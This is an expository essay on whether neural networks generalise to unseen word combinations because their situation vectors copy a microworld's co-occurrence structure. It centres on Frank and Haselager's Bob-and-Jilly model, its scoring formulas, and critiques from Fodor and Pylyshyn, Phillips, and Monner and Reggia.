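# Whether a network's vectors mirror a small world, and whether generalisation depends on it

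## Small worlds, vectors and unseen combinations

An artificial neural network represents what it has learned about a word, an object or a situation as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Since the late 1980s, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued over whether such networks can understand new combinations of familiar things, and if so, how. One proposal is that a network may be able to work out a case it was not trained on if the relations among its vectors match the relations among the things they stand for. This is hard to check against the real world because nobody can write down all the relations in it. Researchers have therefore built small worlds, or microworlds, which are artificial domains with a handful of people, games and places. The experimenter knows all the rules and probabilities of such a world.

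### Bob, Jilly and a network

*Robust Semantic Systematicity and Distributed Representations in a Connectionist Model* (Frank and Haselager, 2006) uses one of these worlds. It has two inhabitants, Bob and Jilly, and ten basic events, such as Bob being outside, the two playing soccer, and Jilly winning. By the rules of this world, Bob and Jilly play soccer only outside and computer games only inside, soccer and hide-and-seek always involve both of them, and they cannot both win. A language of 20 words describes the world in 3,558 sentences, a few of which describe impossible situations, such as "Jilly loses to Jilly inside".

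Two events co-occur when both are true at the same moment. A world's co-occurrence structure is the pattern of which events co-occur and how often. In one small world, for example, soccer always happens outside, computer games never do, and hide-and-seek can happen inside or outside. *Connectionist semantic systematicity* (Frank, Haselager and van Rooij, 2009) uses a larger world, which *Semantic Systematicity in Connectionist Language Production* (Calvillo, Brouwer and Crocker, 2021) describes in detail. This world has three people, four places, three games and three toys, which yield 44 basic events. Some of its regularities are strict (soccer happens only in the street, and chess takes exactly two players), and others are tendencies, such as Charlie's liking for chess.

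The network's task is to read a sentence and produce a vector for the situation it describes. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit does little more than add up the activity that reaches it and pass on a result. Each connection has a weight, a number that strengthens or weakens the activity passing along it. The weights are the network's only form of memory, as *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) explains before criticising the approach. Training means showing the network an input, comparing its output with the correct one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times.

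Frank and Haselager's network has 20 input units, one for each word. It receives a sentence one word at a time, and activity spreads through the intermediate layers to 150 output units. The output values are the network's version of a situation vector, which represents a state of affairs in the small world. The experimenters had computed the correct situation vectors beforehand from observations of which events are true together. An embedding, by contrast, is a vector that a network learns in training. This difference matters because a reported match between a network's vectors and its world may be the experimenters' work.

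### Two ways to encode soccer

That network's input uses an arbitrary code, whose form is unrelated to what it stands for. If "soccer" is 1000, "outside" 0100 and "computer game" 0010, then the first code is as far from the second as from the third. Swapping the codes of "soccer" and "computer game" would lose nothing.

The output side uses an analogical code. Suppose somebody looks in on Bob and Jilly eight times (and suppose, to keep things short, that the two are always in the same place), writing 1 for each event that is true and 0 for each that is false:

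| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| soccer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hide-and-seek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| computer game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row is a vector for one event. The rows for soccer and outside overlap in two places because the events happened together twice, and the rows for outside and computer game do not overlap. The players were outside in both of the looks in which they were playing soccer, so the probability of being outside given soccer is 2/2, or 1. The probability of being outside given hide-and-seek is 1/2, the same as when nothing else is known. Real situation vectors are longer and then compressed, but their overlaps carry the same kind of information. A probability read off a situation vector in this way is called a belief value.

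Overlap helps with new events because training on one event changes weights that other events also use. Suppose a network has eight input units, one for each column, and a single output unit that should come on when the players need coats. All weights start at zero. Training on the row for "outside" raises the weights of the first four units to 0.25 each, so that "outside" produces an output of 1. The row for soccer switches on two of those four units, so soccer produces 0.5 without any training on it, while hide-and-seek produces 0.25 and the computer game 0. These outputs are too small but in the right direction. With a separate unit for each event, the same training would have changed only the weight belonging to "outside", and soccer would still produce 0. *Constituent similarity and systematicity* (Phillips, 2000) describes the same mechanism with colours. If all colour words activate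 the same group of units, training on some of them trains the weights that the others will use.

The term "analogical" is older than these networks. Sloman (1975), in *Afterthoughts on Analogical Representations*, applied it to maps and family trees. The parts of such a representation stand for parts of the thing represented, and the relations among its parts correspond in some specifiable way to relations among the thing's parts. A map shows that one town is north of another by placing its dot above the other's, without a symbol for "north of". Sloman contrasted this with phrases such as "the city 53 miles north of Brighton", which contains the name of Brighton although the city it refers to, London, does not contain Brighton. The correspondence need not be perfect or complete, since a map that leaves out half the towns is still a map. In the table, the whole set of rows serves as the map,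 and overlap serves as distance.

None of this concerns puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to D". Making an analogy in that sense means matching the relations in one domain with those in another, and *Analogy, Cognitive Architecture and Universal Construction* describes Gentner's theory of how people do it. In that theory, "systematicity" means a preference for matching connected systems of relations over isolated ones. The word has a different meaning in what follows.

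Vectors can also be made from the co-occurrence of words instead of events. Frank's *Getting real about systematicity* began by counting how often 7,754 English words appeared next to one another in a large body of text. After some processing, each word had a vector of 400 numbers, and words of the same grammatical category tended to have similar vectors. But these vectors reflect a word's neighbours in text rather than the facts of a world. For example, "inside" and "outside" appear next to similar words, even though Bob can't be inside and outside at the same time.

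### New sentences from old parts

A network that answers correctly on the sentences it trained on may have only memorised them. A more informative test uses an unseen combination, which is an item made of familiar parts that never appeared together in training.

The idea has been central to the field since Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper. They pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity, and contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book, where someone could memorise any entry without knowing the next. They explained systematicity by saying that the two thoughts are made of the same parts, combined by the same rules. They argued that the networks popular at the time had no such parts and rules, so a network that behaved systematically would do so either by accident or because it implemented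 a symbol system.

Researchers still disagree about this. Woydt and colleagues (2025) state in the subtitle of *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that there is "still no human-like systematic compositionality" in neural networks. But in *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on spatial puzzles using meta-learning, in which a network practises learning new tasks. It handled combinations of transformations it had never seen, while much larger language models of the time, including GPT-4o, failed.

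Part of the trouble is that "new" comes in degrees. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, proposed to grade systematicity by how novel the test sentences are, relative to the training sentences:

- Weak systematicity: the network copes with new sentences, but training has already shown it every word in every grammatical position that the word will occupy in the test.
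- Quasi-systematicity: it also copes with new sentences inside sentences, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", provided that some simple training sentence had "Tom" as its object.
- Strong systematicity: it copes with a word in a position where training never put that word.

Hadley argued that people reach the strong grade early. A child at the zoo who hears "this is an otter" may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, without ever having heard the word as the subject of a sentence.

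Judged by this scale, some impressive results came from weak tests. St. John and McClelland had generated all 2,000 sentences of a tiny language, trained a network on 1,750 and found that it interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly. Assuming the 250 were chosen at random, Hadley calculated that training almost certainly included every noun in every position. Each noun fills each position in a tenth of the sentences, or 200, and training would have missed it there only if all 200 were among the 250 held back. The result therefore demonstrates weak systematicity but doesn't test the stronger grades. The same is true of results from any small language from which the experimenter withholds a modest random sample.

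Frank and Haselager deliberately left out of training every sentence with Bob as the object of "beats" or Jilly as the object of "loses to", and every sentence that put the dog inside or hide-and-seek outside. They then tested the network on 88 sentences about winning and losing and 14 about games and places. The 14 are harder in one respect, because the situation is new as well as the wording. The winning and losing sentences are less novel than they look if novelty strictly means a word in a new grammatical position, since "Jilly loses to Bob" was allowed in training and has "Bob" as an object. But Frank and Haselager were testing for what Hadley had called semantic systematicity, which is whether the network assigns the right meaning to a new sentence, whatever its grammar.

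Hide-and-seek outside was missing from the network's training sentences, but it was present in the small world and in the observations used to build the situation vectors. The network therefore had to map sentences about an untrained combination into a space that already included that combination. Calvillo and colleagues note that in their own model, which goes from situation to sentence instead, the structure of the space likewise does not depend on how the experimenter divides training items from test items. A defender of these models can reasonably reply that children, too, see far more of the world than anyone describes to them, but this makes the result depend on where the space came from.

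### Mirroring and reliance

A network's vectors mirror the world if the relations between them match the world's co-occurrence structure. Even if they do, the network may not rely on that structure when it processes something new. The network relies on a structure in its vectors if altering that structure changes what the network does.

A network's vectors can mirror a small world without the network using that structure to generalise. In the coat example, we can keep the four rows of the table but replace the trained weights with a second stage that stores each whole training vector with its answer. This stage looks for an exact match to its input and answers "no coat" if it finds none. Trained on "outside" and "computer game", it gets both right. Given soccer, it wrongly answers "no coat", even though the row for soccer still overlaps with the row for outside and the vectors still faithfully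 represent Bob and Jilly's world. Replacing the four rows with arbitrary codes, both at the input and in the stored vectors, would not change any of its answers.

Sloman had seen the point in ordinary computer programs: it is not enough for a structure that we can describe as analogical to be present, because the program must also contain procedures that make use of it. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, raise a version of it for modern networks. One component may have well-organised representations and the whole may still fail on new items, because some later component does not preserve the organisation. (They mean representations built from reusable parts, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did. That is a different requirement from matching a world's co-occurrences, and a set of vectors could meet either one without the other.)

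Success on new items does not show how a network generalises either. Vegner and colleagues describe a task from animal research in which an animal sees two identical shapes and must then choose another identical pair over a pair of different shapes. Researchers took success as proof that the animal grasped the relation "same". Mike Young and colleagues later showed that some animals were responding only to how much variety a display contained. A network can likewise get an unseen combination right without using the structure that an experimenter has found in its vectors. To find out whether it used that structure, researchers have to measure the vectors and then intervene on them.

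Frank himself warns that nearly all demonstrations for and against systematicity in networks have used hand-made miniature domains, and that their relevance to the real world is doubtful. The warning is fair, but the small scale also lets researchers specify exactly what the vectors should mirror.

There are three main positions on what makes generalisation possible. Frank and colleagues hold that systematicity comes from structure in the world, which a network can exploit once its vectors copy that structure. Phillips holds that similarity between vectors cannot explain systematicity in general, since people readily extend what they know to items that resemble nothing relevant. For example, people who hear that John painted the chair "aka" can infer its colour without knowing the Japanese word for red. Others attribute generalisation to the architecture and the training data. The best recent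 evidence from a small world comes from *The Learnability of Model-Theoretic Interpretation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (Brasoveanu and Dotlacil, 2026), which reports on 140 models of seven architectures trained on an extended version of Frank and colleagues' task. On the hardest test, recurrent networks with gates, which regulate how much the network carries over from earlier words, beat transformers, but a recurrent network without gates did not.

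## The view that generalisation comes from vectors that copy the world

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network could be systematic only by accident or by implementing a symbol system. Frank and colleagues claim to have found a third way. They argue that their network contains no symbol system and behaves systematically because the world its sentences describe is itself orderly.

On this view, nobody has to write the rule "soccer is an outdoor game" into the network. The rule is a fact about the small world, and any faithful record of what happens there will contain it. Premise by premise, the argument runs as follows:

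1. The world has structure. Some events always occur together, some never do, and many make others more or less likely.
2. Vectors built from observations can copy this structure, so that their overlaps correspond to the probabilities of events occurring together.
3. A network that learns to turn sentences into such vectors can exploit the copied structure when it receives a new combination of familiar words.
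4. The network has no symbol system in it, and its architecture has no built-in tendency to combine parts.
5. The network does handle new combinations, and does so reliably.

Therefore a network can be systematic without a symbol system, and the structure of the world explains how.

The word "reliably" is there because Fodor held that systematicity is a law of cognition, so a theory must show why it has to occur, not merely that it can. Frank and Haselager repeat Butler's comparison with a theory of planetary motion, which should have elliptical orbits as a necessary consequence rather than merely permit them. They doubt that human systematicity is quite so lawful, but they accept that a network which succeeds only after careful tuning explains very little, and they designed their experiment accordingly.

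### From observations to situation vectors

The vectors come from the Distributed Situation Space model, which Frank and three co-authors published in 2003 to simulate how readers infer what a story leaves unsaid.

Venhuizen (2017), in *Semantic Theory week 12*, describes the first step in building the vectors as taking snapshots of the world at many independent moments and writing down everything that is the case in each. In practice, a program generates the snapshots according to the rules of the small world. Without rules, a world with 44 basic events, each true or false, would allow 2^44 snapshots, or about 17.6 trillion. The rules exclude most of these by requiring, for example, that everybody is in exactly one place and that if one player wins, the others lose. The world's tendencies determine how often the remaining snapshots occur.

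The next step is to arrange the observations in a truth table. Here are eight new ones, from a world with chess in it:

| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soccer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| outside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These rows could already serve as vectors, but their length grows with the number of observations. Frank's 2005 paper, *Sentence Comprehension as the Construction of a Situational Representation*, used 250 observations, which is manageable, but the number has no upper limit. Frank also thought it more satisfying if the size of a representation did not depend on the amount of data behind it.

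An unsupervised network, which learns without being given correct answers, therefore compresses the table. Frank used a self-organising map with 150 cells, each holding one number for every basic event. The map receives an observation, finds the cell whose numbers are closest to it, and moves the numbers of that cell and its neighbours a little towards the observation. Eventually each cell stands for a family of similar observations, and its number for soccer is roughly the share of that family in which soccer is true. Frank calls this number a membership value. The 150 membership values for soccer form soccer's situation vector.

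For example, suppose a map has only two cells. One takes observations 1 to 4, the other takes 5 to 8, and each converges to the averages of its observations. The vectors are then (0.75, 0) for soccer, (1, 0) for outside and (0, 0.5) for chess.

Sentences can describe more than basic events, so the last step is to combine vectors. Writing μᵢ(p) for the membership value of event p in cell i, the rules are:

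- μᵢ(not p) = 1 − μᵢ(p)
- μᵢ(p and q) = μᵢ(p) × μᵢ(q)
- μᵢ(p or q) = μᵢ(p) + μᵢ(q) − μᵢ(p) × μᵢ(q)

On the uncompressed rows, these rules give 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 for "not outside" and 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 for "soccer or chess", exactly as expected. The rule for "or" follows from the other two because "p or q" means "not both not-p and not-q". In Bob and Jilly's world, "Jilly plays" has the vector for "soccer or hide-and-seek or Jilly at the computer or Jilly with the dog", and "Bob loses" has the vector for "Jilly wins".

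After compression, the arithmetic is only approximate, which affects the scoring. For example, "soccer and soccer" should equal "soccer", but in the two-cell map its first cell has the value 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.5625, instead of 0.75.

### Reading a vector

The belief value of an event p, written B(p) here, is the average of its membership values over the n cells:

B(p) = (μ₁(p) + … + μₙ(p)) / n

The belief value of p in a situation X, where X is any vector (x₁, …, xₙ), is:

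B(p given X) = (μ₁(p)x₁ + … + μₙ(p)xₙ) / (x₁ + … + xₙ)

The measure is useful because X can be any vector a network produces after reading a sentence, not only one that the experimenters made.

"Outside" is true in four of the eight observations, so its prior belief value is 0.5. The value of outside given soccer is 3/3, or 1, and the value of soccer given outside is 3/4, or 0.75. Both fractions have the same overlap of three observations, but the formula divides it by a different total each time. An ordinary distance between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it could not represent that soccer implies being outside but not the reverse. The two-cell vectors give the same conditional values, since 0.75/0.75 is 1 and 0.75/1 is 0.75.

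A comprehension score expresses how far a vector has moved the belief in an event away from its prior. Venhuizen gives the version from the 2009 study. If z has raised the belief in a, then:

score = (B(a given z) − B(a)) / (1 − B(a))

Otherwise:

score = (B(a given z) − B(a)) / B(a)

The score therefore runs from −1 to 1. "Soccer" gives "outside" a score of (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 1, because anyone playing soccer is certain to be outside. "Chess" gives "outside" a score of (0 − 0.5)/0.5, or −1. "Outside" gives "soccer" a score of (0.75 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375), or 0.6.

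Frank and Haselager's 2006 study used an older formula:

score = (B(p given X) − B(p)) / (B(p given p) − B(p))

The formula includes B(p given p), which one would expect to be 1 but usually isn't with compressed vectors. In the two-cell map, the belief in soccer given the vector for soccer is 0.5625/0.75, or 0.75. Even a perfect output could not raise the belief above that, so the formula measures the network against that limit. The two versions of the formula differ more for errors. On the uncompressed rows, soccer rules out chess, which has a prior of 0.25. The newer version gives −1, and the older one gives −0.33. Both have the same sign, so the two versions classify the same cases as errors.

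### The experiment with Bob and Jilly

Frank and Haselager trained the sentence network to output the correct situation vector for each training sentence. These vectors came from a separate network, the self-organising map, which received observations but no sentences.

Most of the sentence network's wiring was random. The input units fed a reservoir of between 80 and 250 units, which were randomly connected to one another, with 85% of the possible connections missing. Frank and Haselager compare the reservoir to a bucket of water in which the waves carry information about what has recently fallen in. Training changed only the connections from the reservoir to a hidden layer of 10 to 40 units, and from there to the 150 outputs.

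The random reservoir supports the premise about architecture, because it would be difficult to attribute much of the network's success to its wiring. Hadley and Cardei's 1999 network was also robustly systematic, but it had different kinds of units for concepts, propositions and the bindings between them, and much of its success probably came from that wiring.

A program drew the 10,000 training sentences at random from the 3,558 that the 20-word language allows. Frank and Haselager withheld sentences with Bob as the object of "beats", Jilly as the object of "loses to", the dog inside, or hide-and-seek outside. They also withheld every sentence with "Bob or Jilly" or "Jilly or Bob" as the object of either verb.

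For comparison with the 88 new sentences about winning and losing and the 14 about games and places, they also tested the network on 100 random sentences, some of which it may have met in training. Frank and Haselager tried many settings, and all except the smallest networks had positive average scores on all three sets. They then trained ten networks with the best setting and different random starting weights:

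| Test set | Part of the situation | Average score | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on winning and losing | game | .80 | 0% |
| | outcome | .30 | 0% |
| | complete | .28 | 0% |
| 14 on games and places | game | .29 | 7.1% |
| | place | .76 | 0% |
| | complete | .27 | 0% |
| 100 random | game | .77 | 2.9% |
| | outcome | .49 | 0.4% |
| | place | .70 | 7.4% |
| | complete | .60 | 2.2% |

A negative score counts as an error. Frank and Haselager conclude that the network clearly behaves systematically, because all the average scores are significantly above zero.

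### What a score of .28 means

A positive score means that the output moved the belief in the right direction, but the belief may still be low. Suppose that Jilly beats Bob at soccer in one observation out of twenty, so that the prior is 0.05. A score of 0.28 then corresponds to a belief of at most 0.05 + 0.28 × 0.95, or about 0.32. Even after the sentence "Jilly beats Bob at soccer", the network's output would imply that Jilly probably hadn't beaten Bob.

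Novelty explains only part of the shortfall. In Frank's 2005 experiment, which used a smaller language and a network with only six intermediate units, even the training sentences averaged .27, while sentences about new situations averaged .18. In the 2006 experiment, the new sentences scored a little under half the .60 for random sentences. This is the best available comparison, but it is rough because the random sentences are also of different kinds.

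A more serious problem is that the 88 sentences about winning all describe the same winner. If somebody beats Bob, the winner must be Jilly, and if somebody loses to Jilly, then Jilly has won. The count confirms this, since two verbs, four possible subjects and eleven ways of mentioning or omitting the game make 88. A network could learn from "beats" and "loses to" that somebody won without learning who. If Bob and Jilly each win in a fifth of the observations, this network would raise the belief in Jilly's victory from 0.2 to 0.5. It would score 0.3/0.8, or .375, without a single error, while the real networks scored .30 on the outcome.

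So the outcome scores do not show that the networks worked out who beat whom. A score for "Bob wins" on the same sentences would have helped to show whether they did, but Frank and Haselager report scores only for the events that the sentences describe. Brasoveanu and Dotlacil discuss this weakness using the example "Charlie beats Heidi". They propose also scoring competing events, such as Heidi winning, and requiring low scores for those. They note that the 2009 study already included competing events, so the objection applies to the 2006 result but not to the 2009 one.

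Frank and Haselager write that training described Jilly's victories only with "wins" and "loses", but their exclusions from the training language do not guarantee this on their own. The exclusions leave in "Jilly beats someone", and the only person Jilly can beat is Bob.

The 14 sentences about games and places are better evidence, because the network had never had to produce those situations. Their complete score of .27 is the least informative number, because a network that understands half of a two-part statement still gets a positive score for the whole, as Frank pointed out in 2005. With the eight observations, a network that is given "they play soccer outside" but produces only the vector for "outside" scores 0.6 for the complete situation.

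When the parts were scored separately, the place, which these sentences name last, scored .76. The game scored only .29, compared with .77 in random sentences, and about one sentence in fourteen moved the belief in the game the wrong way. When the combination was new, the networks still extracted some information about the game, but much less than usual.

### The same vectors with different training

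Frank's 2005 paper compares its network with an identical one that Frank and his co-authors had trained earlier on the same task. The earlier network learned its training sentences but failed on sentences about new situations. For the first half of those sentences, its average score was negative, and the error rate was almost 70%.

Frank changed only the training. The earlier procedure had adjusted the weights once per sentence, after the last word. The weights leaving an input unit change only when that unit is active, so a word that never came last kept its random starting weights. Frank adjusted the weights after every word and trained for 500 passes through the sentences instead of 220. The error rate for the first half of the new sentences fell to 20.6%, and the average score became positive.

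The small world and its situation vectors were the same both times, so vectors that copy the world are not sufficient for generalisation. This is consistent with Frank and colleagues' claim that a network exploits the structure, because a network can't easily do so when the connections from a third of its words, including both names, are untrained. But the explanation has to include the training as well as the world.

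### The larger world of 2009

The 2009 study repeated the approach on a larger scale. *Connectionist Semantic Systematicity in Language Production* (Calvillo, Brouwer and Crocker, 2016) reports that the study sampled 25,000 situations in a world of 44 basic events. A competitive layer, in which cells compete to respond to each observation, compressed the resulting vectors to 150 dimensions. The language had 40 words and 13,556 sentences.

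The sentence network also changed, from a fixed reservoir to a simple recurrent network. The new network's intermediate layer receives a copy of its own previous activity along with each new word, and training adjusts weights throughout the network.

Many of the 13,556 sentences describe impossible situations, and many of the others are paraphrases. After making small changes to the grammar, Calvillo and colleagues counted 8,201 possible sentences but only 782 distinct situations, or about ten sentences per situation. A network can therefore process a sentence it was not trained on and produce a vector that it has produced many times before.

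For this reason the 2009 study distinguished four levels of test. Brasoveanu and Dotlacil kept the levels when they extended the study, and their own training and test sentences illustrate them:

| Level | Example of what is withheld | Did training include the target situation? |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "Charlie" with "soccer", although "boy" with "football" means the same | yes |
| Sentence | Charlie and Heidi as the pair in "beats" or "loses to" | yes |
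| Complex event | chess together with a particular kind of place | no, only its parts |
| Basic event | Charlie playing with a doll | no |

Basic events are the hardest because their vectors can't be built from simpler ones. The vector for a complex event such as "Charlie plays chess and is inside" is the product of two vectors that the network has already learned to produce. But "Charlie plays with the doll" is a single basic event with its own column of the truth table, and the situation space has no separate vectors for Charlie and dolls that could be multiplied to produce it.

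The structure of the world would have to help most here. In Venhuizen's list of rules, each toy belongs in specific places, each person has a preferred toy, and some people frequent specific places. A network can therefore learn from sentences about other people with dolls which dimensions tend to be active when somebody plays with a doll, and from sentences about Charlie with other toys which dimensions go with Charlie's playing. The correct vector for Charlie with the doll should overlap with both sets, so a network in which each word makes its usual contribution will produce a vector somewhere near it.

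Frank and colleagues report that their model, after training on particular sentences, could understand new ones, including sentences about new situations. They conclude that systematicity arises robustly and in a psychologically plausible way. The test set was small, with about 80 sentences by Brasoveanu and Dotlacil's count, compared with about 350 in Brasoveanu and Dotlacil's own retest with modern architectures. Calvillo and colleagues also got good results with a network that works in the opposite direction, producing sentences from situation vectors.

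None of this isolates the contribution of the vectors. The 2009 paper, as quoted by Monner and Reggia (2013) in *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks*, says the model uses structure in the world, in language, and in the mapping between the two. The mapping might account for most of the generalisation. In a small language, "outside" makes the same contribution to almost every sentence, and a network could learn that contribution even if the vectors for different events had no informative overlaps. Training the same network on scrambled vectors would separate the two explanations, but neither the 2006 nor the 2009 study is known to have included this control.

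### Truth conditions with probabilities

The situation vectors also amount to a theory of meaning. In formal semantics, to know what a sentence means is to know its truth conditions, the possible states of the world in which it would be true. Each observation in the truth table is a possible state, and the row for soccer shows the states in which "they play soccer" is true. Because states appear in proportion to their probability, the row also carries information about what else is likely when they play soccer.

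Brasoveanu (2026), in *Distributed Situation Models*, describes situation vectors as probabilistic representations of truth conditions. His example is "the pencil is in the cup". The standard formal meaning, in(pencil, cup), mirrors the structure of the sentence but leaves out what people automatically infer, that the pencil is probably vertical. A situation vector can represent both the statement and the inference.

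Brasoveanu also found that the earlier versions systematically underestimate probabilistic inferences because of the way their programs sampled situations sequentially. He replaced this method with Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, in which a program moves step by step through a pool of situations known to be consistent with the rules. It accepts or rejects each step so that, in the long run, every situation appears in proportion to its probability. Vectors trained on 250,000 such samples accurately captured both the strict rules and the tendencies.

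Frank and Haselager relied on the 2003 finding that belief values accurately estimate the small world's probabilities. If Brasoveanu is right, the estimates were less accurate than that finding suggested, and the earlier sentence networks learned from vectors that understated the world's tendencies. This weakens the argument only slightly, since an analogical representation does not have to be perfect. But because the networks generalised to some extent with a flawed copy, it is harder to say which parts of the structure a network needs.

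A theory that identifies meaning with co-occurrence also gives the same vector to events that always happen together. Calvillo and colleagues note that in the 2009 world "someone wins" and "someone loses" have identical meanings, since every winner comes with a loser. English speakers would not call these sentences synonymous. Frank answers that the vectors are meant to represent only the situation, one of several levels at which people represent a text. Differences in wording still affect the network's intermediate layer. When he and his co-authors compared activity there, it was most similar for sentences that differed only in wording, less similar for those that made different statements about the same situation, and least similar for those about different situations. People confuse sentences in memory in the same order, most often those that differ only in wording.

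### Are there really no symbols?

Monner and Reggia doubt the premise that the network has no symbol system. Frank and colleagues claim that their model has the same combinatorial properties as a symbol system, but Monner and Reggia reply that these properties largely define a symbol system. They suspect that the network acquired one in training. Its symbols would be latent, meaning patterns of activity that are spread over many units and can't be seen in the wiring.

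To show that this can happen, Monner and Reggia trained a recurrent network. It received a scene with two to four objects, each with a shape, a colour and a size, and then a sentence such as "the blue pyramid is on the green block", given as a sequence of speech sounds. It had to identify which objects the sentence referred to, and it succeeded with new scenes and sentences. Monner and Reggia then built a simpler version to find out how the network's memory worked. This version behaved like a vector symbolic architecture, a scheme in which long vectors serve as symbols, and arithmetic on those vectors binds an object to its properties and later retrieves the properties.

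This shows only a possibility, as Monner and Reggia acknowledge. They had not examined the network of Frank and colleagues, and to their knowledge nobody had analysed it in a way that would reveal or rule out latent symbols. If they are right, Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that systematic networks implement symbol systems would stand. But the networks would learn the symbols, so nobody would have to build them into the architecture.

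Frank's later work gives some indirect support to the idea that networks can do without explicit symbols. In *Getting real about systematicity*, Frank trained a recurrent network and a symbolic grammar on the same 702,412 English sentences and compared how well they predicted the words of 361 sentences from novels. The grammar did slightly better and was more sensitive to scrambled word order, but the two models' predictions correlated very strongly. The experiment used no small world or situation vectors, so it cannot show that networks generalise because their vectors copy the world.

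The experimenters used symbols to prepare the small-world experiments. To get the target for a sentence, they translated the sentence into a logical formula, then applied the rules for "not", "and" and "or" to the vectors of the basic events. Venhuizen's slides show this intermediate step. The network learned from vectors built with formulas, though it contained no formulas itself.

A defender of this view has a good reply for "and". The uncompressed vector for "soccer and outside" records the moments when both were true, and an observer could make that record without knowing any logic. "Or" is harder to defend, because the target for "a girl plays chess" covers both the case where Heidi plays and the case where Sophia does, whereas a child who hears the sentence usually sees one particular girl. A network that received one such occasion at a time might settle on something like an average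 of the two situations, which would be close to the right target. But Frank and Haselager gave their network the finished combination for every sentence.

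## The view that similarity between vectors is not enough

In Bob and Jilly's world, training on "outside" teaches a network something about soccer, because the two vectors overlap. Critics of the similarity view accept this, but object that people also cope with new combinations whose parts resemble nothing that would help, and that some relations cannot be expressed as distances between vectors.

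### Why a network could have gaps

Fodor and Pylyshyn aimed their argument at networks in general. It has four premises:

1. Thought is systematic: whoever can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. A theory of the mind must rule out unsystematic minds, not merely allow systematic ones.
3. Networks allow both. One can connect a network so that it handles both thoughts or only one of them, and nothing in the design makes the gap unlikely.
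4. The only known mechanism that rules out gaps is a symbol system.

Therefore networks do not explain systematicity unless they implement a symbol system.

The third premise is easiest to see with inferences. Anyone who can conclude P from "P and Q and R" can also conclude P from "P and Q". In a symbol system, a single operation extracts a part from any statement of this form. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, a separate node stands for each whole statement, so a designer can include one inference and leave out the other. A designer could also build a mind that simplifies statements with three or five parts but not those with two or four, or only statements it learned on a particular day. A designer could decide always to add related nodes together, but someone would still have to explain how the same rule comes to hold in natural minds.

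Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered whether similarity could replace shared parts. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference works because "slower than" means the same thing both times. If its two uses were only similar, one would have to say what kind of similarity guarantees the conclusion. It is not enough that both relations are transitive, because "furrier than" is transitive too, and rabbits being furrier than Ferraris implies nothing about speed.

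The third premise looks weaker for networks that learn. Phillips points out that if learning counts as part of the architecture, a single change of weights often gives a network several abilities at once. The question is then whether networks that learn can generalise as broadly as people do.

How far people generalise is also in dispute. Van Gelder and Niklasson noted that most people can reason from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P" when the subject is familiar, but do much worse when it is abstract. If thought depended only on structure, the subject should make no difference. Phillips and Halford, in *Systematicity*, reply with an experiment that used meaningless materials. Four nonsense strings, such as PEJ and BIP, stood for the corners of a square, and two shapes stood for horizontal and vertical moves. Participants saw a string and a shape and had to predict the resulting string.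 The experimenters never mentioned the square, and each new set had different strings and shapes but the same structure.

On the fourth set, 12 participants averaged two errors in their first pass through the eight questions. Someone who noticed only surface regularities, such as that no string leads to itself, would average 3.34. Since the strings didn't resemble anything that would help, only the structure could have carried over. The evidence is modest because the difference is significant only on a one-sided test.

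Phillips and Halford then gave a much easier version of the task to a small feedforward network, in which activity flows only from input to output. After the network had learned one set, they reset only the three weights from a single input unit and retrained it on seven of the eight questions. It learned all seven in four of the ten runs, and in each of those four it failed the eighth.

### A chair painted mango

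Phillips argued in earlier work that standard networks cannot be strongly systematic if each word has its own unit, because training on a word in one position does not adjust the weights that handle it in another. The obvious remedy is to start with similar vectors for similar words, learned on a previous task. In his 2000 paper, Phillips assumes that such vectors are available and examines the limits of this remedy.

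In the example, a network must infer from "John painted the chair red" that the chair is red. It receives the context and the last word, and must output that word. Suppose that it has learned to name colours, and that all colour words now use the same n units, while m units represent the context. A linear network, which only multiplies and adds, then has (m + n) × n weights, and Phillips asks for one training example per weight. With five context units and three colour units, that makes 24 examples, however many colours there are. Eight independent examples would in fact be enough, because each provides a target for all three outputs, so similarity works even better for ordinary colours than Phillips allows.

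Suppose that John painted the chair mango. The network represents "mango" as a fruit, so the word activates the fruit units, and training on colours has not changed the weights that lead from those units to the answer. A defender can reply that colours and fruits share a broader category, since people learn both by identifying things, and that their vectors therefore have something in common.

Phillips answers with the meaningless word "aka". English speakers have never learned it by identifying anything, but they can still say that the chair is aka. One reply is that "aka" consists of familiar letters, so the similarity could lie there. Phillips responds that the same problem then returns one level down. If meaningless words have different dimensions from ordinary words, the network needs training on at least one meaningless word for each dimension, whereas people can use the first one they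 hear.

This answer assumes that the network spells out its answers. Such a network could use the same units for the letters of "aka" as for those of "red", and what it had learned about copying letters would apply to both. It would still have to pass the letters through in the right order, and that depends on how it processes its input, not on how similar the words are.

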